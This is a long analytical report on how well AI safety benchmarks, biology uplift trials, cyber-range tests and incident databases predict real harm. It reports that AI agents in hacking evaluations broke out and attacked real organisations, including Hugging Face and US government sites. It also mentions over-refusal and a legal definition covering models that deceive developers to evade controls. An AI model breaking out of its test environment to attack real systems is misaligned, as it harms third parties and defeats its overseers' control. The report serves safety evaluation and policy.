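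Safety tests can also agree weakly because they measure different behaviours. A model might avoid racial slurs but still favour men for engineering jobs, and good tests of these two behaviours would disagree. Desai and colleagues therefore do not treat weak correlations as proof that the tests are badly made. They left out tests with several turns of conversation, which excludes most realistic simulations of cyberattacks. Their findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

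### One score for refusing harmful requests

Refusal should be one of the easier safety concepts to measure, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a refusal score reflects a single tendency, using the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests from Stanford University. Four of the collection's datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests. The average pass rate was 92–94% on three of them, too high to tell the models apart, and 67% on the fourth, HarmBench.

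Stewart and colleagues analysed HarmBench using item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. If refusal is a single tendency, one number for each model should predict well which requests it will refuse. They hid 20% of the results, fitted several versions of the method to the rest, and compared how well each version predicted the hidden results.

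The best version with one number per model performed clearly worse than a version with three, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The one-number version typically gave the actual result a probability of about 72%, and the three-number version about 77% (both converted from the paper's error measure).

Copyright differed most from the other two. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric in training, and a model that didn't memorise it passes without refusing. When the researchers removed the copyright requests, two numbers still predicted better than one, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%, so the remaining requests may come fairly close to measuring a single tendency.

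Combining copyright requests with other requests in one score can hide differences between models. In this analysis, HarmBench has 298 direct and contextual requests and 100 copyright requests. Suppose one model passes 90% of the first group and none of the second, and another passes 56% of the first group and all of the second. Both score 67%, but the second model fails about four times as many non-copyright requests.

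Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal scores and found 13 requests that the two groups passed at different rates. When they matched the models separately within each of the three kinds of request, only one of these differences remained. Much of the apparent difference may therefore have come from combining the three kinds, although the researchers don't rule out real differences between the companies. They had only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models to compare.

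The results also depend on the scoring. Two language models judged the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks. HarmBench's own scoring system might have produced a different pattern.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety benchmark can also measure little more than a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the scores correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. The paper called this "safetywashing" and proposed that safety research pursue goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

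If most of the differences between models on a safety test follow from their size and training, the test would add little to a compute threshold, because a regulator who already knows the models' compute could predict much of the ranking without running the test.

Later evidence supports the 2024 finding for only some kinds of safety test. Desai and colleagues found that several tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. However, scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong negative correlation with capability.

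Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (over-refusal), and tests of these two tendencies ranked models in nearly opposite order. Scores on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, correlated far more strongly with scores on other over-refusal tests than with scores on tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. These tests therefore measure something that a general capability score would not capture.

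A safety test can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability, because better reasoning might help a model avoid stereotypes. Tests of dangerous capabilities should show some correlation. Hacking requires programming and reasoning, so a hacking test would be suspicious if its ranking of models were unrelated to their skill at either.

### When a flawed test still ranks models usefully

A regulator with a small staff might reply that it only needs to know which models to examine first, and that a flawed test can show this. Stewart and colleagues partly agree, saying that a combined score can still rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and also concluded that benchmark scores remain useful evidence, as long as the people interpreting them consider what the test measures, how evaluators ran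 it and whether its questions were in the training data.

The reply is strongest for general capability. Knowledge and reasoning tests rank models similarly, so the faults of any one test are unlikely to change the order much. A regulator choosing 10 of 50 models for closer examination could use almost any of these tests and get much the same list, though it would still risk missing a specialised model.

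To rank models reliably, a benchmark must also produce scores that are far enough apart. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. When the best models' scores are that close, their order may depend on prompt wording or chance. HELM Safety's three saturated refusal datasets may still identify an unusually weak model, but they can't reliably rank the rest.

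For many safety concepts, benchmarks can't reliably rank models because different tests of the same concept produce different orders. A regulator who wanted to examine the ten most biased models would get different lists from different bias tests, and would have no validated test for choosing between them.

A combined score also can't support a claim about a particular risk. If a rule concerned help with chemical or biological weapons, the regulator would need HarmBench's results for that subject alone, but HarmBench has only 56 such requests. At a pass rate of 67%, the 95% margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the whole test. A regulator would need many more requests on each risk to compare models precisely.

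Even a reliable ranking can't show where to set a threshold. If a regulator correctly ranked 50 models from most to least able to help with a cyberattack, the tenth model might be harmless, or the fortieth might be dangerous. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would need to know what people could do with each model outside the test.

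## Do benchmark scores predict real harm?

No published study appears to have compared AI models' benchmark scores with the damage people did using those models. Researchers have tested parts of the connection, mostly by giving volunteers or AI agents a harmless version of a dangerous task. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, and their experience helps in judging how much such tests prove.

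### What would count as proof

It can take years to find out whether a drug saves lives, so doctors often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. They call this kind of proxy a surrogate endpoint, and it can be misleading.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous example. Heart attack survivors who have extra, irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, but according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether treatment reduced the risk. The researchers chose patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave each a drug or a placebo. Over an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as NEJM Journal Watch reports. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia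 Suppression Trial* (2010) advises doctors to abandon treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a valid surrogate. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once doctors know its value, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell them nothing more about the outcome. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the outcome, the second condition is:

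P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

Extra heartbeats failed this test. They predicted death in untreated patients, but patients taking drugs that reduced the extra beats died more often, probably because the drugs could also set off fatal rhythms.

For AI, *Z* would be the model an attacker uses, *S* its benchmark score and *T* the damage. Two models with equal scores would have to lead to equal expected damage, regardless of their training or tools. This relationship would also have to hold when someone deliberately changes the score. Suppose a company removes virology papers from a model's training data, and the model's score on a virology test falls by half. If the model can still help an attacker grow cells and interpret a failed experiment, the expected damage may fall by much less.

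Nobody can test this criterion directly, because researchers can't randomly assign terrorists to AI models, and large attacks are too rare to compare across models. Researchers can instead randomly assign volunteers and count how many complete a safe task that resembles part of an attack. The volunteers' success is still a surrogate for real harm, though a closer one than a test score.

The last step, inferring harm from volunteers' success, depends on judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of a 2025 laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Too few such outbreaks have occurred to check that ratio.

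### Virology on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, contains questions about how to solve problems in virology experiments. Models and experts both answered in a format where each question has 4 to 10 statements and an answer is correct only if it picks out every true one, so guessing rarely works. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55–61% without human help. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Such results have influenced AI companies' decisions to add safeguards.

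The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The score in that report also omits the 172 questions that require images, so two scores on the same test may not be comparable.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without biology training could use the models to solve biology problems. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants with model access also outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

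The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, assisted novices scored 28%, about half the score of the latest models alone, though part of that gap may be because the models have improved since the study. Only ten of the study's 57 participants took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 worked on programming tasks.

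### The same question in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial with physical experiments. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

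The tasks imitated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. In the core series of tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

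Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from a three-quarters reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the participants with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates could be due to chance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could also have made no difference or reduced success.

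Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected completion rates of 27% with the models and 12% without. The models' strong benchmark results had been one reason for concern. METR says, in a post by one of the trial's authors, that the trial suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. This is probably the best available evidence on whether written biology scores predict practical help, and it is evidence against assuming that they do.

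There is little other laboratory evidence. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory with no wet-lab experience tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a short protein. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Why the trial doesn't show that models are safe

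Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, far higher than they observed. At the observed rate without models, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence, so it could easily have missed an effect that would matter to a regulator.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or combine the steps into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and an attacker might have more time or already know some biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. No large laboratory trial appears to have tested this.

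*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) questions whether the participants' inexperience was the main obstacle. It re-examines the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a collection. Of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the correct ones, but only 12 finished the task, so most appeared to have failed during the lab work.

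Many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used fragments and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which puts the success rate at the bench at 41% instead of the 21% calculated from all 56. The higher figure may be too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Still, it suggests that bad advice from the models was a substantial part of the problem.

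Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in earlier models' advice, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. This suggests that the newer models give better advice, but a new trial would be needed to show whether more novices succeed with it. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models.

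Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, add that a novice can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks but can need years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. More than half of the participants without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult, but DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expected. Jia and Rodriguez both write for SecureBio, which also developed the virology test and so has an interest in it being taken seriously.

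CAST was a good trial, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied its findings to many heart conditions it had not studied. A policymaker would make the same mistake by citing Hong and colleagues' trial as evidence about trained biologists or about the models of late 2026.

### From hacking exercises to a simulated network

Capture-the-flag exercises test hacking skills separately, whereas an attacker usually has to combine them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on both separate and combined skills for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

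The institute also built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

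The exercise score would have predicted this result poorly. If every step had been as hard as an expert-level exercise and the model had only one independent try at each, its chance of completing all 32 would have been 0.73³², or about 1 in 24,000. It actually succeeded in three of ten attempts, presumably because many of the steps were easier and it could recover from failures. Any estimate of attack probability based on exercise scores, such as those from Cybench, has to account for differences like these.

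A month later, the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be chance. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which The Decoder describes as a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

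### What a defended network would add

The Last Ones has no active defenders and lacks the defensive software that companies often use. It also does not penalize the model for actions that would trigger a security alert. In a well-run company, an alert at the fifth step might prompt someone to disconnect the affected computer, and the attacker might never reach the remaining 27 steps. The model starts with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

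Researchers have begun to add defenders to such simulations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.6 to run both an attacking team of AI agents and a defending one. Without a defence, the attackers took over both of the study's simulated networks, one of which had about 20 computers in seven segments. The same model completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. The difference may come from the study's networks, whose weaknesses included default and reused passwords, or from having several agents work together. A regulator who saw only one of these tests could judge Opus 4.6 very differently from one who saw only the other.

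Real attackers face the defences their victims have. In the extortion and espionage campaigns that Jackson and colleagues describe, people directed the AI. A person can choose the target and help the model past a step where it would otherwise fail, so testing the model alone can miss part of the danger.

Attackers can also look for organisations with poor security. A small company whose network nobody monitors at night may resemble The Last Ones more than it resembles a bank, so the lack of defenders does not make the simulation irrelevant. But neither campaign provides a success rate to compare with the institute's three out of ten.

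### Errors in both directions

The evidence suggests that no single correction would make benchmark scores match real danger, because tests leave out some things that make an attack harder and others that make it easier. If benchmarks always overstated danger by about the same amount, a regulator could correct for this with a higher threshold.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* argues that biology benchmarks built from images and charts selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. In OpenAI's benchmark, agents instead interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks. A model that reads a clean published image correctly may be less reliable when a novice uploads a blurred photograph of a failed experiment. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image.

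Tools can make a model more dangerous than its benchmark score indicates. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says AI agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work by themselves. A written test of the underlying model would not measure this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also warns that added software can make available help that the model alone would refuse to give.

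Some newer tests include a longer workflow. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on the results. The laboratory was simulated, so the test still left out the physical work that most of Hong and colleagues' participants failed at.

Persistence has a large effect on results in hacking tests. The AI Security Institute stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, but Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker could pay for more tokens or start again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But attempts on a real network would be less independent, since the first might alert the defenders.

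A test also usually measures success at an assigned task, so it can miss harm an agent does outside its instructions. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Low scores used to be more informative than high ones. METR explains that companies could once cite models doing worse than experts on biology benchmarks as evidence that the risk was low. The benchmarks only had to test knowledge that an attacker would need for this argument to work; they didn't have to predict harm. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the argument no longer works, and a high score doesn't show how much practical help a model gives.

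METR proposes running randomised trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use for each release. Hong and colleagues' trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for developing the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Time and staff are bigger obstacles than money. The trial took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it ran.

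Two trials a year for five years would produce ten comparisons between benchmark scores and measured uplift. With that many, researchers could distinguish a correlation from chance only if it were above about 0.63. They could therefore tell whether the scores strongly predicted uplift, but might miss a weaker relationship.

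## What can incident datasets show?

Incident datasets record harm that occurred outside a test, while a benchmark score gives only indirect evidence of such harm. But somebody has to notice each harm, connect it to an AI system and report it, so public datasets capture only a fraction of what happens. They can show that a kind of harm is possible, but rarely how common it is.

### The AI Incident Database

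Members of the public have submitted reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID) since 2020, and human editors decide which ones to include. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about, so the database depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

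The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. They don't investigate the allegations. They normally leave out routine outages, general criticism of a product, and benchmark failures with no consequences outside the test.

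An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it counts if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

Editors file all the articles about one event under a single incident number. If the same system later causes a similar harm in a similar way, they can record the new event as a "variant" of the first. Some cases have no obvious boundaries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count this as one incident or as one for each family, and it is unclear when the harm began or ended.

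The AI Incident Database's standard form has no field for severity, so a fatal crash and a court filing with invented citations each count as one incident. Researchers can add their own classifications of harm, but by 2024 the most detailed one covered only 214 of more than 750 incidents. The database lists public policy researchers among its users, and its best-known figures reach policymakers through Stanford University's annual AI Index.

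### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relies on software to find AI incidents. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. Another model uses three articles about each event to fill in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm.

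To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries most similar to a new one and uses a language model to judge whether any of them belong together. However, the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so an article about a lawsuit six months later is likely to become a separate incident.

This can inflate the count considerably. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

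The OECD's monitor is much larger than the AIID. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. The OECD intends the monitor to provide evidence for policy and regulatory decisions. The European Commission wants incident reporting under the AI Act to align with the monitor and the OECD's common reporting framework.

### Reports that the law requires

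Mandatory reports come from companies, which know about events that no journalist has heard of. Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of fundamental rights.

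Article 73 of the Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to report incidents to national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker says the deadlines run from two to 15 days, depending on the incident's type and severity. But according to the National Law Review, the amendments of July 2026 postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so providers will probably file few reports under Article 73 before then.

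Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. A faulty model inside a hiring system could therefore lead to two reports in different offices, and outsiders might see neither. The AI Office also has an anonymous tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and a complaints channel for businesses that build on another company's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

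California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. The definition covers:

- death or injury resulting from tampering with a model, theft of its weights, or loss of control over it;
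- harm from a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it;
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

Members of the public can also report such incidents. From 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary, which may give lawmakers their first official figures on frontier AI incidents. According to Ziosi and her co-authors, the way incoming reports are sorted is one of the choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. A similar reporting duty begins in New York in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline.

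### From 233 incidents to 362

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) confirms that the AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%. The OECD's monitor also shows a sharp rise, with a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. Three quantities determine such a count:

Recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The count of recorded incidents can rise because people use AI more, because there are more harms per use, or because a larger share of harms is recorded. Only harms per use describes how dangerous an average use is. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the share of harms recorded stayed the same, harms per use fell by 22%. Nobody knows whether use doubled, because there is no count of uses across all AI systems.

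Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many chatbot conversations in the United States include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had such conversations. The researchers applied this rate to estimated American users of all chatbots, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's figures on how well its models responded, they estimated that conversations with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

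The share of these conversations that went badly therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, although the total harm grew by two-thirds. Over the same period, matching records in the AIID rose from two to 12. Someone relying on the database would have seen a sixfold increase in this harm, even though its rate per conversation had fallen by nearly half.

These estimates assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, which may not be true of companion apps popular with teenagers. After allowing for some of the uncertainty, the researchers gave a 59% probability that use was rising while harm per use was falling, and 10% that both were rising. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, at least one trend was too small to classify. They could not classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

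Press attention affects the share of harms that reach a database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that growing public interest in AI leads to more reports, but individual failures may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. Databases are most likely to record sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that harms such as emotional dependence build up slowly and rarely produce a single event to report.

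Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident must pass through to enter a database, from someone detecting the harm to the report fitting the database's definition of an incident. If, as an illustration, 70% of incidents got through each stage, about 12% would reach the database. Raising the pass rate at one stage to 90% would then increase the count by 29%, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

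Definitions and methods change too. The OECD adopted its current method of classifying news in November 2024 and has been relabelling older events to match. The AIID's editors keep adding incidents from past years, so the 2025 total will probably grow. In an expanded guide the editors released in October 2026, Atherton and McGregor warn against comparing safety by incident counts without a defensible measure of exposure.

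Incident counts are equally unreliable for comparing companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, but both companies' products have huge numbers of users. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) adds that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in the data. Placing extra duties on companies with many recorded incidents could therefore penalise those that look hardest for problems and publish what they find.

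### No catastrophe so far

A company might argue that its model is safe because people have used it many times without a catastrophe. Statisticians have a simple method, the rule of three, for working out how much this proves. If each use independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the chance of none in 1,000 uses is:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

The highest rate compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes the chance equal to 5%:

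*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

If no catastrophe occurs in a large number of uses *n*, the upper limit on the catastrophe rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand uses without a catastrophe are therefore consistent with a rate of up to about one in 333. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, aviation's limit per flight-hour, would take about three billion uses without a catastrophe.

Popular chatbots have had more than three billion uses, but those uses are not independent trials. Copies of a model share flaws, and somebody who discovers how to get past its safeguards can tell thousands of others. AI agents can also influence one another. METR found that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation joined the attack. If 1,000 uses came from ten versions of a model, and all the uses of each version succeeded or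 failed together, they would amount to only ten independent trials, and the limit would be about 26%.

It is also unclear what should count as a trial. The risk of a catastrophe might depend less on the number of conversations than on how long a capable model is available to the few people who would misuse it. Suppose a trial is one year with one frontier model in use, and 100 such years have passed without a catastrophe. The limit is then 3% per model per year, which would allow an average of 1.5 catastrophes a year with 50 models in use.

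The rule also works only if the probability stays constant. Developers replace their models every few months, give them new tools and connect them to more systems, so a safe record from 2024 is weak evidence about an agent released in late 2026. Attackers also adapt, and may not attempt a difficult attack until a model is good enough to help.

Finally, the limit holds only if someone detects every event. That is a reasonable assumption for an attack that kills hundreds of people, though investigators might not learn that the attackers had used AI. For less visible harms, the limit can be far too low. If people noticed only one in ten of these harms, the true rate could be as high as about 3% even after 1,000 uses with no recorded harm.

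### How the 2026 break-ins became known

The Hugging Face case shows that the company responsible for reporting an incident can be slow to learn the facts. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A duty on OpenAI to report the incident would therefore have produced no report in the first week.

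Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, which dated back to April according to the Anadolu Agency. Anyone counting incidents at the end of June would have missed these break-ins because they weren't yet public. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

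In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had disclosed more cases, in which its agents probed US government websites during the summer. Whether such cases enter a database depends on what the agents achieved. The AIID's editors don't treat every blocked probe as a near harm, but unauthorised access to patients' records through a Medicare portal would qualify as an incident.

Sources disagree on whether the EU AI Act required the companies to report break-ins of this kind. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Huijts, a competition lawyer, argues that it may therefore not cover incidents in controlled test environments. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. It also says that the Commission found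 the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for more information.

OpenAI appears to have handled its incidents inconsistently. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes one formal report to the Commission. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

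California's definition of an incident would probably not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, because most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in apparently injured nobody. The state's figures might therefore have omitted the most informative AI incident of the summer, even if OpenAI had followed the law exactly.

### What incident data are good for

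Incident data, such as news reports and company investigations, can reveal harms that nobody thought to build a benchmark for. One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, even without a count of how often the systems were used. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and OpenAI's case may have prompted Anthropic to look for its own.

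Risk analysts can also use the data to test forecasts, mainly those that are too low. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded harm as a lower bound on actual harm. Suppose investigators document ten AI-assisted extortion campaigns in a year. That refutes a forecast of at most five, but not a forecast of 100, because the other 90 may have gone unnoticed. Analysts can also use incident records when estimating how often attacks happen without AI's help.

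Comparisons between kinds of AI system are possible if analysts check how much bias would be needed to explain the result. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a measure called the E-value. For an observed ratio of risks *RR*, it is:

*RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

If the recorded rate of harm were twice as high for fully automated systems as for supervised ones, the E-value would be 3.4. A hidden factor could then explain the whole difference only if it were associated with both automation and recorded harm by a factor of at least 3.4 each. Press interest might be that strongly associated with both, so a twofold difference would be weak evidence. A tenfold difference, with an E-value of 19.5, would be much harder to dismiss.

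Near misses may be the most valuable data, because they are far more common than disasters and can have the same causes. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 1,000 harmful actions in a year and its staff stop 990 of them. A public database would contain at most the ten that staff did not stop. From the company's own log, managers could learn how often the agents attempt harmful actions, that human review stops 99% of them, and that removing the review could increase the harm a hundredfold. *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that people seldom report controls that worked, and the AIID's definition of near harm usually excludes cases in which a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

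Public records also tend to lack the detail that engineers need to prevent a repeat. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) finds that the records mostly contain high-level descriptions. Under a draft of the EU's Code of Practice, companies were to report more detail, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

Aviation has collected such information for decades. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry routinely examines its failures. Better aircraft and training also contributed,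 so the figure doesn't measure the effect of reporting alone.

An AI version would need similar protection, because an engineer who reports that an agent nearly escaped its test environment may expose the company to bad publicity or a fine. The EU's tool lets engineers report anonymously, but it is designed for reporting suspected violations to an enforcer, so they may not use it for ordinary near misses.

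## How long does a benchmark threshold stay meaningful?

Incident reports arrive after the harm, so a regulator who wants to act before a model's release will use test scores. But a benchmark score can lose its meaning within months, while a law that refers to it may stay in force for many years. Models may become too capable for the test to measure, or its questions may turn out to be faulty or leaked. The result may also depend on the software around the model, and companies may start aiming for a particular score.

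### Saturation

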